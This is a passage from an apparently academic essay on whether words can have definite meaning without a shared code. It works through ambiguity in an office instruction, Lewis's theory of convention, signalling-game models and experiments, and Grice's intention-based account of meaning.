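# Whether words can have a definite meaning without a shared code

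## What it takes for words to mean something definite

A central question in the philosophy of language is what makes a word, a sentence or an instruction mean one thing rather than another. A natural answer is that speaker and hearer share a code, which pairs signs with meanings. Philosophers have argued since Plato about how much this explains. The question now matters in practice because people give instructions in ordinary language to AI systems, many of them built on large language models (neural networks that learn to predict text and then, usually, to answer and act on requests). For example, a manager might send the instruction "Delete the old reports with the drafts" to a human assistant or to such a system.

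English grammar allows two groupings of these words. On reading A, "with the drafts" describes "reports", as "with the red door" describes "house" in "the house with the red door", so the manager wants to delete only the old reports that have drafts attached. On reading B, it modifies "delete", so the manager wants to delete the drafts along with the old reports. "Old" also needs a cut-off. If the only candidates are one year and thirty days, the two groupings and two cut-offs give four readings.

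The choice affects what happens to the files. Suppose a folder holds three reports, and "the drafts" means the two drafts in this folder. The first report is three years old and has a draft attached as a separate file. The second is also three years old but has no draft. The third is two months old and has a draft attached in the same way.

| Grouping | Cut-off for "old" | What the assistant deletes |
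|---|---|---|
| A | one year | the first report |
| A | thirty days | the first and third reports |
| B | one year | the first and second reports and both drafts |
| B | thirty days | everything in the folder |

### Ambiguity and its neighbours

Only the difference between A and B is ambiguity in the strict sense, where one string of words has two or more meanings in the language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives a similar example, "superfluous hair remover", which can mean a hair remover that nobody needs or something that removes superfluous hair. Logicians use brackets to distinguish such groupings, but ordinary written English does not.

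"Old" is context sensitive, which means that what it contributes to a sentence depends on the situation. The standard example is "I", which refers to a different person for each speaker, though nobody concludes that it has a different meaning for each. Similarly, English does not have one sense of "old" for things over a year and another for things over thirty days. "Old" is also vague. It has borderline cases, which can remain even when the context is perfectly clear. Everyone in an office may agree that three-year-old reports are old and last week's are not, and still have no view about one from eleven months ago.

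"The drafts" is also context sensitive, because the files it refers to depend on which folder the manager has in view. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) finds the same context sensitivity in a published exchange between the writer Amanda Guinzburg and ChatGPT. The chatbot's output included an invitation to send over "those pieces" and a promise of an assessment based on reading "them". Readers take both expressions to refer to her essays, but the standing English meanings of the words don't determine that by themselves.

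An instruction can also be underspecified, meaning that it lacks information the hearer needs to choose what to do, even when every word in it is clear. "Delete" doesn't specify whether the files should go to a recycle bin or be permanently erased. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who announces a visit to "one of my sisters". The phrase has a single meaning, but it doesn't tell the listener which city the speaker will visit. "Old" can be underspecified too, if nothing in the context supplies a cut-off and the assistant has to find one elsewhere.

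The ambiguity and the missing cut-off are worth keeping apart because they need different fixes. The manager can remove the ambiguity by rewording ("the old reports that have drafts"), but only adding a date will supply the missing cut-off.

The discussion so far concerns sentence meaning, which is what the words mean in the language, regardless of what the speaker had in mind. Speaker meaning is what a person means by an utterance on a particular occasion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010), someone who lives in South Bend, Indiana, is asked about the weather there and replies that South Bend "is not exactly Hawaii". The sentence expresses the trivial truth that the two places are not identical, but the speaker means that South Bend's weather is a good deal worse. The British philosopher Paul Grice noted in *Meaning* (1957) that what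 a particular speaker means by a sign may well differ from its standard meaning. Neale's *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language* credits him with further distinguishing what a sentence means, what the speaker said by uttering it, and what the speaker meant. The manager's sentence has both A and B as meanings. On this occasion she may have said B and also meant that the assistant should have tidied the folder months ago.

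An ambiguous sentence doesn't have to leave anyone in doubt about what it means. "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds" can mean that the same person has an accident every 10 seconds, but hardly anyone notices that reading.

### Finding the meaning and fixing it

Suppose the assistant settles on reading B with a one-year cut-off after recalling how the manager cleared the folder last spring. That explains how the assistant reached the interpretation, but not what would make it correct. Last spring's clear-out is evidence for B, but B may be correct for another reason, for instance because the manager had it in mind when she wrote.

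Philosophers draw a related distinction between what an expression means and the facts that give it that meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with an anthropologist who studies a distant community's table manners. She can describe which actions count as polite there, or she can ask how any set of rules comes to govern a group at all, and fully answering one question does not answer the other. The philosopher David Kaplan's example is the Pig Latin word "ohsnay". It means snow, which is a fact about meaning in Pig Latin, but the explanation for why it does belongs to history or sociology.

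Ordinary speakers manage well without that second kind of knowledge, a theory of how "that" came to be a word whose reference shifts with the situation. They work out what "that" refers to in one conversation after another, so they presumably have some implicit grasp of how its reference shifts. This is a reason to be cautious about two quick arguments. Hearers rely on dictionaries and habits, but it does not follow that these make words mean what they do. Nor does the fact that nobody can look inside the manager's head show that her intentions have no bearing on what her words mean.

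Not knowing the correct reading is also different from there being no correct reading. If the manager had a one-year cut-off in mind but left for the airport without saying so, the assistant just doesn't know the correct reading. But if the manager copied the instruction from a checklist without thinking about a cut-off, and neither the language nor the habits of the office supply one, no further evidence will show whether the eleven-month-old report should go, because there is no correct reading to find. A phone call would resolve either case, but in the second the manager would be making a new decision rather than reporting what she had meant.

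Words are indeterminate in meaning when no fact makes one reading of them correct. The best-known defender of indeterminacy, the American philosopher W. V. Quine, thought it went far beyond careless checklists. He claimed that where two rival translation manuals disagree, there is no fact about which of them has the meaning right. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* distinguishes this from the claim that the meanings of foreign sentences are hard to discover, or that the evidence for them is always incomplete.

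### Three senses of "without an agreed code"

"No agreed code" can describe at least three situations, and an answer about whether the assistant could understand the manager in one of them may not apply to the others.

Lacking a shared code may mean only that nobody ever explicitly agreed on what the signs would mean. Human language must have begun this way, since people would have needed a language to reach such an agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that we can hardly suppose a "parliament of hitherto speechless elders" met and agreed to call a cow a cow. John Locke appealed to tacit agreement, in which things are as if people had agreed although they never did. Many philosophers think this has the same problem, since it is hard to say what language even the imagined negotiators would be using.

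However, people can coordinate without agreeing to. David Hume's example was two men in a rowing boat who synchronise their strokes without promising each other anything. Inmates of prisoner-of-war camps have come to use cigarettes as money with nobody directing them. These are conventions, which are regularities that people keep to because they expect others to, where another regularity would have served as well. Most later discussion starts from the definition given by the American philosopher David Lewis. A group can therefore have a code that nobody agreed on, so the lack of an explicit agreement does not prevent words from having a definite meaning.

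In a stronger sense, doing without a shared code means doing without conventions too. Imagine that the manager points at the folder and mimes crumpling a sheet of paper and throwing it over her shoulder. The assistant may well understand her, even though the office has no custom of using that mime for anything. Grice observed that some things, including certain gestures, have the kind of meaning words have without being conventional in any ordinary sense. The American philosopher Donald Davidson extended the thought to language itself. He called knowledge of linguistic conventions a "practical crutch", which people need in practice but could in theory have done without from the start. That is much more contentious than the claim about Russell's elders, because getting one simple request across with a mime does not show that a whole language could work without conventions.

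In the most demanding sense, the two parties start with nothing in common, including language, customs and a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. The mime fails if the assistant has never seen anyone throw paper away. Repetition may not help either, because any run of past cases fits many continuations, as the economist Robert Sugden points out in an argument set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a signal has gone with deletion every time so far, one observer may expect deletion to continue, and another may expect deletion until Friday and archiving after that. Sugden concludes that people who converge by learning from experience must already share some standard for which patterns to carry forward. The philosopher Brian Skyrms is more optimistic because, in his models of signalling, chance differences in how the players start out are enough to select one system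 of signals over another. They disagree about how a code could get started, and that question remains open even if Davidson is wrong about conventions.

### How definite is definite enough

The answer also depends on how much determinacy is required. A strict standard requires each word to have exactly one referent, the thing or things it stands for, so that "the drafts" picks out these two files and no others. A looser standard considers only the sentence as a whole, so a statement is determinate if it has one truth condition, a single way the world has to be for it to be true. Orders are not true or false, but the condition under which someone has carried out an order plays the same role. The table of four readings gives four such conditions. A still looser standard requires only that the words, taken with the situation, settle the practical question at hand.

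Quine's doubts concern both words and whole sentences, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* separates his argument about the reference of words from his argument about translation. According to Nimtz's *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (2005), Quine and Davidson both try to show that people's use of language is compatible with indefinitely many radically different ways of pairing words with things, and they infer that there are no facts about what names and similar terms designate. A philosopher could accept that conclusion about words and still think that sentences have definite truth conditions, because changes in what the individual words stand for can cancel out, leaving each sentence true in the same circumstances as before.

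The practical standard is not simply lower than the other two. A customer who says "I ordered filet mignon" has not specified whether the meat should come cooked or raw, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but the location settles this, since a raw fillet will annoy him in a restaurant and not at the butcher's. Something similar can happen with the manager's folder. If every report in it is three years old and has a draft, and the software removes a report's draft whenever someone deletes the report, all four readings result in the same empty folder, so the assistant doesn't need to resolve the ambiguity. Clear words can also leave out what someone needs to know in order to act. "One of my sisters" is clear but doesn't help someone who has to book the flight, and an assistant who knows that the manager meant reading B with a one-year cut-off may still not know whether she wants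 the files to be recoverable.

### Five positions

Philosophers have given five main answers to the question of what, if anything, fixes meaning, and some of them borrow from one another.

- **Convention.** Lewis and other conventionalists hold that words mean what they do because a population keeps up a convention of using them in that way.
- **Intention.** For Grice, what speakers intend to get across to their hearers comes first, and the meaning of words and sentences derives from it.
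- **Interpretation.** Davidson held that a speaker's words mean whatever makes the best overall sense of what she says and believes, whether or not she and her interpreter share any conventions.
- **Indeterminacy.** Quine's view is that all the facts about how people use a language still leave rival interpretations standing, with nothing to make one of them the correct one.
- **Connection to the world.** On a view that takes its lead from Saul Kripke's work on names, a word has its meaning through a link to the thing it stands for, such as a causal history that runs back to the occasion when someone introduced the word.

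## The view that conventions fix meaning

Russell's speechless elders would have needed a language to agree on one. Quine's *Truth by Convention* (1936) contains a well-known version of the same circularity, applied to logic. Some philosophers of the time held that logic was true by linguistic convention. On their view, "if", "not" and "every" mean what they do because people decided to count certain sentences containing them as true.

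There are infinitely many logical truths, so people could not approve them one at a time, and their decisions would have to be general. One decision might be that whenever "if p then q" is true and p is true, q is to count as true. Suppose "If it is raining, the match is off" and "It is raining" both count as true. To conclude that "The match is off" also counts as true, someone has to reason that the decision covers every case of a certain kind, that this is such a case, and that the decision therefore applies. That reasoning already uses the logic that the decision was meant to create. Applying a further convention that permits this step would require the same kind of reasoning, so the regress never ends. Quine also stated the difficulty in terms of communication, saying that people could tell each other the conventions for "if" and "every" only by using those words.

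Quine considered whether people might adopt conventions through their behaviour and put them into words later, much as they spoke before anyone wrote a grammar. He conceded that this fits what people do, but he could not see what adopting a convention in this way would consist in. If people first agree that "Cambridge" on its own refers to the Cambridge in England, and then talk accordingly, the convention has a clear role. Without the agreement, their behaviour is hard to distinguish from that of people who have no convention, and "convention" may become "an idle label".

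### Lewis's definition

David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) gave an account of what Quine had found missing. Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people do well by fitting their choices together and can do so in more than one way. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, retell his example of a dropped telephone call. If both people redial or both wait, they aren't reconnected. When Lewis was growing up in Oberlin, the original caller redialled and the other person waited. The opposite rule would have worked just as well.

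Lewis's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in full, covers a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation. The regularity is a convention if it meets five conditions:

1. Everyone conforms to it. In Oberlin, original callers redial and the people they called wait.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Each person might like the other to pay for the second call, but both care much more about finishing the conversation.
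4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, on condition that at least all but one do. When the rest of Oberlin follows the rule, nobody wants a lone exception.
5. There is an alternative that people could not follow at the same time, and everyone would prefer general conformity to that alternative if at least all but one conformed to it. The rule that the person who received the call redials is such an alternative.

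These facts must also be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

This answers Quine, because adopting a convention without announcing it means having certain expectations and preferences, and those affect what people do. An Oberlin caller who learned that everyone else had switched to the opposite rule would switch too. By contrast, eating is not a convention even though everybody does it, because people would keep eating whatever they expected others to do.

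Lewis appealed to salience and precedent to explain how the expectations could arise before people could talk about them. The first time a call drops, both people do whatever occurs to them, and sometimes their choices fit, either by luck or because one option was salient, meaning that it stood out to both of them. That success is a precedent, which gives them a reason to expect the same behaviour next time. Enough successes produce the mutual expectations in the definition.

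Lewis also gave an example of a salient signal, in which someone who finds quicksand warns later travellers by sinking a scarecrow in it up to the chest. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, objects that this works only if the traveller already takes the scarecrow to represent a person, potentially herself, and its position to represent sinking. The ability to treat one thing as representing another is part of what the theory was meant to explain. Skyrms had raised the related doubts that some coordination problems have no salient solution and that people may need to communicate before they can have common knowledge. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden defend Lewis by arguing that he derived common knowledge from shared background information and shared habits of inference. Huttegger replies that this does not explain how people come to have reason to believe they share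 these.

### Two lanterns

The objections would matter less if a code could arise among creatures with no such knowledge. We can check this with Lewis's own model of communication, the signalling game. In his example, taken from the story of Paul Revere, the sexton of a Boston church sees how the British are approaching and hangs lanterns in the belfry. Revere sees the lanterns and organises the defence. Suppose the British are equally likely to come by land or by sea, the sexton can hang one lantern or two, and Revere can defend the land or the shore. Both men succeed if the defence is in the right place, and otherwise both fail.

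Each man has four possible plans, which makes sixteen pairs of plans. A pair's success rate is 100% if Revere ends up in the right place whether the British come by land or by sea, 50% if he does in only one of those cases, and 0% if he does in neither.

| Sexton's plan | Revere: one = land, two = sea | Revere: one = sea, two = land | Revere: always land | Revere: always sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
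| One for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Two for land, one for sea | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always one | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always two | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two pairs of plans always succeed, two always fail, and twelve succeed half the time. Lewis called the pairs that always succeed signalling systems. In a signalling system, either man would do worse by changing his plan alone, which makes it what game theorists call a strict Nash equilibrium. Huttegger shows that in games like this one, with equal numbers of states, signals and acts, only signalling systems are strict Nash equilibria. If the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere always defends the land, neither would gain or lose by changing his plan alone, so they have less reason to keep those plans.

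Nothing in the game favours one signalling system over the other. One lantern can mean land or sea equally well, and if a population has come to use it to mean land, that is because of the population's history.

### How a code can arise by reinforcement

In reinforcement learning, actions that have worked before become more likely. In a simple version, the sexton has one urn for land and one for sea, and each urn starts with a ball marked "one lantern" and a ball marked "two lanterns". Revere has an urn for each signal, with a "land" ball and a "sea" ball in each. When the British approach, the sexton draws from the urn for their route, hangs that number of lanterns and puts the ball back. Revere draws from the urn for the signal he sees and acts on what he draws. After a success, each man adds another ball of the kind he drew to the same urn. After a failure, they change nothing.

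Suppose that in the first round the British come by land, the sexton happens to draw "two lanterns" and Revere happens to draw "land". The sexton will now use two lanterns for land, and Revere will respond to two lanterns by defending the land, each with probability 2/3. This also changes the chances of defending against a sea attack, although none has occurred. The sexton is still equally likely to draw either signal from his sea urn, but Revere will defend the shore only one time in three if he sees two lanterns, compared with one time in two if he sees one. So one lantern for the sea is more likely to succeed and gain a ball. The overall success rate has risen from 1/2 to 37/72, or about 51%. If the next success pairs one lantern with the sea, it rises to 5/9, or about 56%.

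Neither man has any expectations or intends to tell the other anything. A different first draw could have sent them towards the opposite code. *David Lewis in the Lab* (Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, 2015) cites a proof by Argiento and colleagues that with two equally likely states this kind of learning leads to one of the two signalling systems. Huttegger had proved much the same for the replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which plans that do better than average become more common in a population.

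The proofs do not carry over to unequal odds. If nine attacks in ten come by land, Revere can succeed 90% of the time by always defending against a land attack. The lanterns then make no difference to the outcome, so the sexton gains nothing by using them informatively. Game theorists call this pooling. Huttegger proved that whenever one of the two states is more likely, some populations reach a signalling system and others end up in outcomes such as pooling.

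With a third state, the pair can get stuck in another way. In Lewis's full version the British may also stay at home, and the sexton can hang no lanterns, one or two. Suppose that no lanterns and one lantern have both come to mean that the British are staying at home, while two lanterns mean that they are coming by either land or sea. This is partial pooling, in which the signals carry only some of the information. If the three states are equally likely, the pair succeeds two-thirds of the time, because Revere has to guess whenever he sees two lanterns. If the sexton alone starts to use one lantern for the sea, Revere will go home. If Revere alone starts to treat one lantern as a sea warning, he will defend the shore on nights when the British stay at home.

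Partial pooling is rare with three states. Bruner and colleagues cite a study in which 4.7% of starting populations ended in partial pooling under a version of the replicator dynamics. They also cite a study of reinforcement learning in which it became more common as the number of states rose from three to eight. Partial pooling is also less secure than full communication. If the sexton happens to stop using one lantern for quiet nights, Revere loses nothing by changing how he responds to one lantern, and the signal can then be put to a new use. According to Huttegger, random changes of this kind can break up states of partial communication, but not signalling systems.

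Strictly, the sexton and Revere in the urn model do not have a convention in Lewis's sense, because they have no expectations or common knowledge. But there are independent reasons to think Lewis's definition is too demanding. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Its members don't know that an alternative exists, so their language doesn't meet Lewis's definition, yet it seems as conventional as any other. Burge concluded that a convention is arbitrary because of the situation rather than because of what the participants believe about it. On that looser understanding, a code that arises by reinforcement can count as a convention.

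### A test with students

Bruner and colleagues tested these predictions on students at the University of California, Irvine, in 20 sessions, each with six senders and six receivers. The computer paired senders with receivers at random in every round. The sender saw a symbol such as @ or ! and chose one of two signals, such as # or %. The receiver saw only the signal and tried to pick the sender's symbol. The pair then learned what had happened in their own round but not in anyone else's. Each treatment lasted 60 rounds, and players earned $4 for a success or $1 for a failure in each of two randomly selected rounds.

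The experimenters tried to rule out salience. They chose symbols with no natural order and no obvious link to one another, and the computer shuffled the positions of the choices on the screen. They also didn't tell players how likely each symbol was, so receivers couldn't decide in advance to pick the common one every time.

| Condition | Runs | Runs that reached or came close to a signalling system |
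|---|---|---|
| Two states, equal odds | 4 | 4 |
| Two states, 70% and 30% | 8 | 7 |
| Two states, 90% and 10% | 8 | 4 |
| Three states, equal odds | 10 | 3 |

With two equally likely states, most players were following a shared code by the 30th round. Most groups did not reach a perfect code, partly because players made occasional mistakes or briefly tried something else. In some groups, players also stubbornly kept to the wrong signal or response. In the seven successful runs of the 70% condition, receivers were right about 90% of the time in the last ten rounds. In the eighth run, receivers picked the more common symbol and were right about 70% of the time. One of the four failures in the 90% condition was a clear case of pooling, and two more came close.

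The three-state results fit the theory less well. Bruner and colleagues had expected signalling systems in most runs and partial pooling in some. Only three of the ten runs produced a clear system, and none settled into partial pooling. However, success rates were better than chance in nearly all the runs and were still rising when the experiment ended, so 60 rounds may have been too few.

The experiment is good evidence that people can develop a code without agreeing on one, but it is weaker evidence about how the first language began. The players already spoke a language, and although the instructions avoided the words "sender" and "receiver", they described the sender's choice as a "signal". The players' speed also suggests that they were doing more than the urn model describes. When the experimenters simulated 12 simple reinforcement learners in the easiest version of the game, the learners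 took 6,789 rounds on average to reach 95% of the best possible score. The players came close to that standard within 60 rounds.

### From signals to languages

Lantern signals are much cruder than sentences. As Lepore and Stone point out, one lantern could mean that the British are coming by land or be an order to prepare the land defences. The sexton would hang it in the same circumstances and Revere would respond in the same way, so nothing in the game determines which it means. In English, "There's a bug on your back!" and "Swat the bug!" clearly differ in meaning, even though people say both in the same situation to get the same response.

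In *Languages and Language* (1975), Lewis treated a language as a function that assigns each sentence a truth condition, represented as the set of possible worlds where the sentence is true. There are infinitely many such functions. One matches English except that it swaps the truth conditions of "The folder is empty" and "The folder is full". The question is what makes a population users of English rather than of this variant.

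His answer was that a population uses a language if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language, sustained by an interest in communication. Speakers are truthful in a language if they try not to say sentences that are false in it, and hearers are trusting if they believe that the sentences others say are true in it. People who say "The folder is empty" generally try to say it only of empty folders, and their hearers come to believe that the folder is empty. They are therefore truthful and trusting in English and not in the variant.

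Lewis had to change his definition of convention to cover trust, because trust is a matter of belief, and belief is not an action people choose for its results. He replaced the fourth condition with the requirement that expecting others to conform gives each person a good reason to conform. The speaker has a practical reason, because she wants her hearers to understand her, while the hearer has a reason to believe, because what people say when they try to tell the truth is evidence of how things are.

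Several philosophers doubt that the convention exists, because people lie. Drivers keep to one side of the road because almost everyone wants to avoid a crash, but a speaker who wants to deceive has reason to exploit her hearers' trust. Lepore and Stone consider the reply that people deal with one another repeatedly and punish liars, so honesty benefits speakers in the long run. They prefer to drop the idea that meaning consists in expectations about when people will use a sentence, so that lies pose no special puzzle.

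### Sentences nobody has used

A more serious objection concerns sentences that nobody has ever uttered. English contains infinitely many sentences, and people understand new ones all the time, so they can't have learned a separate convention for each. If a colleague recited a sentence with four hundred nested clauses, no one would take her to be trying to tell them something true, and Lewis accepted this. But if nobody would trust the sentence, a convention of truthfulness and trust cannot give it a truth condition. A language that matches English on every sentence people would use, but assigns different truth conditions to the sentences they wouldn't, would fit the population's behaviour equally well.

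The natural reply is that the long sentence gets its meaning from its words and how they combine. That seems right, but it shifts the explanation away from Lewis's convention, which links whole sentences to truth conditions. Lewis offered a defence in 1992, but John Hawthorne and Stephen Schiffer found it inadequate. On Wayne Davis's alternative account, people conventionally use each word to express an idea, and a sentence's meaning follows from those ideas and from its structure, whose contribution is also partly conventional. A finite number of conventions could then give meaning to infinitely many sentences.

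Davis's proposal seems the more promising of the two, though it brings back something like Quine's problem about logic. Speakers still have to apply general conventions to new cases. A speaker who knows what "report", "old" and "with" mean must also be able to combine them, and in the same way as her neighbours. Some philosophers credit speakers with tacit knowledge of rules for combining meanings, but then those rules, rather than any convention, may fix much of what a sentence means.

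### How much of language is conventional

The linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar objection. He accepted that there are linguistic conventions but denied that they are fundamental to language. He saw a language as a system of rules that an individual speaker tacitly knows, and he thought linguistics should study that knowledge and stop assuming that speakers share a language.

Lepore and Stone argue that an innate language faculty fits badly with Lewis's account of convention. Children learn their native language quickly from limited experience, which Chomskyan linguists attribute to an innate faculty that determines much of the language's structure. If two speakers combine words in the same way because they have the same innate faculty, neither needs expectations about the other. They would also fail Lewis's fifth condition, which requires that they could have followed a different rule.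 Honeybees signal in a similar way. Their dances indicate where nectar is, and bees with a different evolutionary history might have used different movements, but an individual bee has little choice about how to dance.

But even with an innate faculty, children have to learn whatever distinguishes their language from others, such as that "draft" is the word for a draft, and they can learn it only by matching the people around them. Lepore and Stone themselves keep Lewis's link between meaning and coordination but treat convention as only one way to achieve coordination, alongside innate mechanisms and improvisation. People can understand a newly coined word the first time someone uses it, before anyone has a settled expectation about it. So convention plausibly explains why the words of an established language have their standing meanings, but it is a poor explanation of how people combine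 them or understand a novel use.

### Conventions with oneself

Almost all philosophers have assumed that a convention needs a group. Andrei Marmor argued that one person cannot have a convention with himself, because coordination problems arise from not knowing what someone else will do, whereas people know how they themselves have behaved. Cailin O'Connor disagrees in *Convention for One* (2026), arguing that people forget what they have done and develop arbitrary signals to make up for it.

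One of her examples is Kate, who has to take a pill well before breakfast and sometimes takes it when she wakes in the night. By morning she can't remember whether she did, so she starts turning the medicine bottle upside down after taking the pill. This is a signalling game with two states (pill taken or not), two signals (bottle upside down or upright) and two acts (leave the pill or take it). The sender is Kate at night and the receiver is Kate in the morning, and the opposite code would have worked as well. Lewis had briefly mentioned a possible convention among "different time-slices of the same man", but he seems to have thought it unusual and not literally a convention.

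O'Connor also counts some routines as conventions, such as always feeding the cats at bedtime so as not to feed them twice. One objection is that every habit would then qualify. She replies that convention is a vague category with clear and borderline cases, and admits that she has no decisive answer to someone who insists that conventions are social by definition. Kate's bottle is a more persuasive example than the cats, at least for a theory of meaning, because its position carries information that she needs and could otherwise get wrong. If O'Connor is right about the bottle, one person can have a code, as long as there are two occasions on which she has to treat a sign in the same way.

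Kate still cannot decide what words mean for everyone else. Staudacher (2010), in *Use theories of meaning between conventions and social norms*, starts from Humpty Dumpty's boast in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* that a word means whatever he chooses it to mean. The puzzle is that people give words their meanings, yet no single person can give a word its meaning in a public language. Staudacher thinks conventions alone cannot resolve this puzzle, and adds social norms, under which some people have more power than others over how a word should be used. An office where everyone has to follow the manager's definition of "old" might be a small example.

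### Convention without agreement

Conventionalists therefore don't need to assume that speakers ever agreed on what words mean. The manager and her assistant never had to settle what "delete" would mean, and neither did their ancestors, because a population can arrive at a shared use through trial, error and imitation. But conventionalists do hold that meaning requires a convention, which Davidson denied. If half the office used "delete" for erasing files and half for archiving them, and nobody could tell who belonged to which half, the word would have no settled meaning there, even if a meeting had once agreed on one. Yet the conventions of English allow both groupings of "Delete the old reports with the drafts", so they limit what the manager's sentence can mean but don't determine which reading her assistant should act on.

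## The view that speakers' intentions fix meaning

A reader could choose between the two groupings of the manager's sentence by asking what she had in mind when she wrote it. Paul Grice made the much stronger claim that speakers' intentions explain why words have meanings at all, including the standing meanings that Lewis attributed to convention.

Grice began by distinguishing natural meaning from nonnatural meaning, which is the kind words have. If a child's spots mean measles, in the natural sense, then the child has measles. But three rings on a bus's bell can mean, in the nonnatural sense, that the bus is full, even when the conductor is mistaken and there are seats left.

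Nonnatural meaning requires more than a regularity. People tend to put on a tail coat before going to a dance, so anyone who sees them can guess where they are going, but the coat doesn't mean that its wearer is going to a dance in the way that three rings of a bus's bell mean that the bus is full. By that standard, the lanterns in the urn model don't mean anything, however reliably Revere responds to them, because the sexton in that model doesn't intend to tell him anything.

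### Grice's three clauses

Consider again the manager's mime of throwing away a crumpled sheet of paper, which no office custom gives a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* sets out the 1957 analysis in three clauses. Applied to the mime, they require the manager to intend that:

1. the assistant delete the files;
2. the assistant recognise that she intends this;
3. this recognition be part of the assistant's reason for deleting them.

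Grice arrived at these clauses through a series of cases. Someone who leaves B's handkerchief at a murder scene intends the detective to believe that B is the murderer, as the first clause requires. But he hasn't told the detective anything, and the second clause excludes him because he doesn't want the detective to recognize his intention. That clause doesn't exclude Herod, who presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist. Herod openly intends her to believe that John is dead, but the head would convince her whatever she thought about his intentions.

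The third clause excludes the Herod case, and Grice explains it by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A man who sees a photograph of his wife being too familiar with someone else will become suspicious even if he finds it by accident. If an acquaintance draws the same scene for him, he will become suspicious only if he thinks the acquaintance is trying to inform him, since otherwise the drawing might be a doodle.

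Requests follow the same pattern. Grice could throw a pound note out of the window to get rid of a greedy visitor, but this wouldn't mean anything, because the visitor would chase the money whatever Grice's reason for throwing it. A little push could mean that the visitor should go, because it works by showing the visitor what Grice wants. The manager's mime is like the push, because a ball of paper on the carpet gives the assistant a reason to delete something only as a sign of what the manager wants.

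Grice added two restrictions. First, the hearer's recognition of the speaker's intention has to be a reason for the response, not just a cause of it. If a special grunt made someone blush whenever he recognised its purpose, the grunt would not thereby mean anything. Second, only the speaker's primary intention counts. If the manager wants the files gone so that an auditor won't find them, her aim of thwarting the auditor is not part of what her mime means.

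The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson gave a counterexample to the analysis in 1964. A man arranges some evidence for a friend to find, knowing that the friend is watching but thinks he hasn't been noticed. The man may intend the friend to believe what the evidence suggests, to recognise that he wants this, and to treat that as a reason for believing it. These intentions satisfy all three clauses of the analysis, yet the man is manipulating his friend rather than telling him anything.

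Grice responded to such cases with longer definitions. One has five clauses, the last of which requires the speaker to intend that the hearer recognise the intention in the fourth. Devitt (2020), in *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions*, finds it hard to believe that any speaker's mind contains all this. Grice had said from the start that he didn't want to fill our talking lives with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". He pointed out that we rarely formulate intentions explicitly in other areas either. If a man puts a cigarette in his mouth and reaches into his pocket, we can tell from the context what he intends, and Grice thought we recognise speakers' intentions in much the same way. Devitt replies that if the intentions aren't there, they can't explain anything. This seems too quick as a reply to the three-clause version, since people can intend to strike a match without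 rehearsing the thought, but it is more convincing against the fifth clause.

Devitt also doubts that meaning something requires an audience. People mean what they write or say when they make notes, try out lines for poems or talk to themselves. One reply is that someone making notes is communicating with her future self. This would fit Kate and her medicine bottle, but Devitt finds it implausible as a general account. In his view, a speaker means something by expressing a thought, whether or not she also aims to communicate it to someone.

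### From one gesture to a language

Grice states his three clauses without mentioning words, rules or customs, so on his account people could mean things by their actions before they had any code. This avoids the problem of Russell's speechless elders. A gesture that succeeds once can then serve as one of Lewis's precedents.

The second half of Grice's plan was to explain sentence meaning in terms of speaker meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, this was part of a larger aim to give a naturalistically respectable account of nonnatural meaning. He first suggested that a sentence means whatever people in general intend to get across by uttering it. Later he said that speakers have procedures "in their repertoire". One such procedure for English speakers is to utter "The door is closed" when they want a hearer to think that they believe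 it is closed.

To cover sentences that nobody has used, Grice distinguished basic procedures for words from "resultant" procedures for sentences. Someone who knows the procedures for "delete", "old" and "report", and for ordering words of those kinds, can in principle work out the procedure for "Delete the old reports". This resembles Davis's proposal about conventions for words, and leaves a similar question about why different speakers combine the words in the same way.

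The plan also assumes that intentions already have definite content. The manager's mime is about these files rather than others because her intention is about them, but then what makes her intention about them? Devitt raises this problem for the popular idea that a speaker refers to whatever she intends to refer to, which he says moves the problem only "a short distance". He adds that three-year-olds refer to things, although the ability to think about language develops in middle childhood. If he is right, an account of the first words should not require their speakers to have thought about reference. Grice can say that the mime requires no such thoughts, but it does require the manager to think about what the assistant will make of her intentions, which is a lot to require of the first people who meant anything.

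### Can anyone mean anything by any word?

Humpty Dumpty makes his boast about words after saying "There's glory for you" and telling Alice that by "glory" he meant "a nice knock-down argument". If speaker meaning depends only on the speaker's intentions, it is not obvious what stops him from meaning this.

Woodfield's *On Referring Referentially* recounts how the philosopher Alfred MacKay raised this objection against Keith Donnellan. Donnellan had argued that people can use a description to refer to someone it doesn't fit. For example, a guest who asks "Who is the man drinking a martini?" may be asking about a particular man even if the man's glass contains water. MacKay thought this allowed speakers to use any description to refer to anything, as long as they had the right intention.

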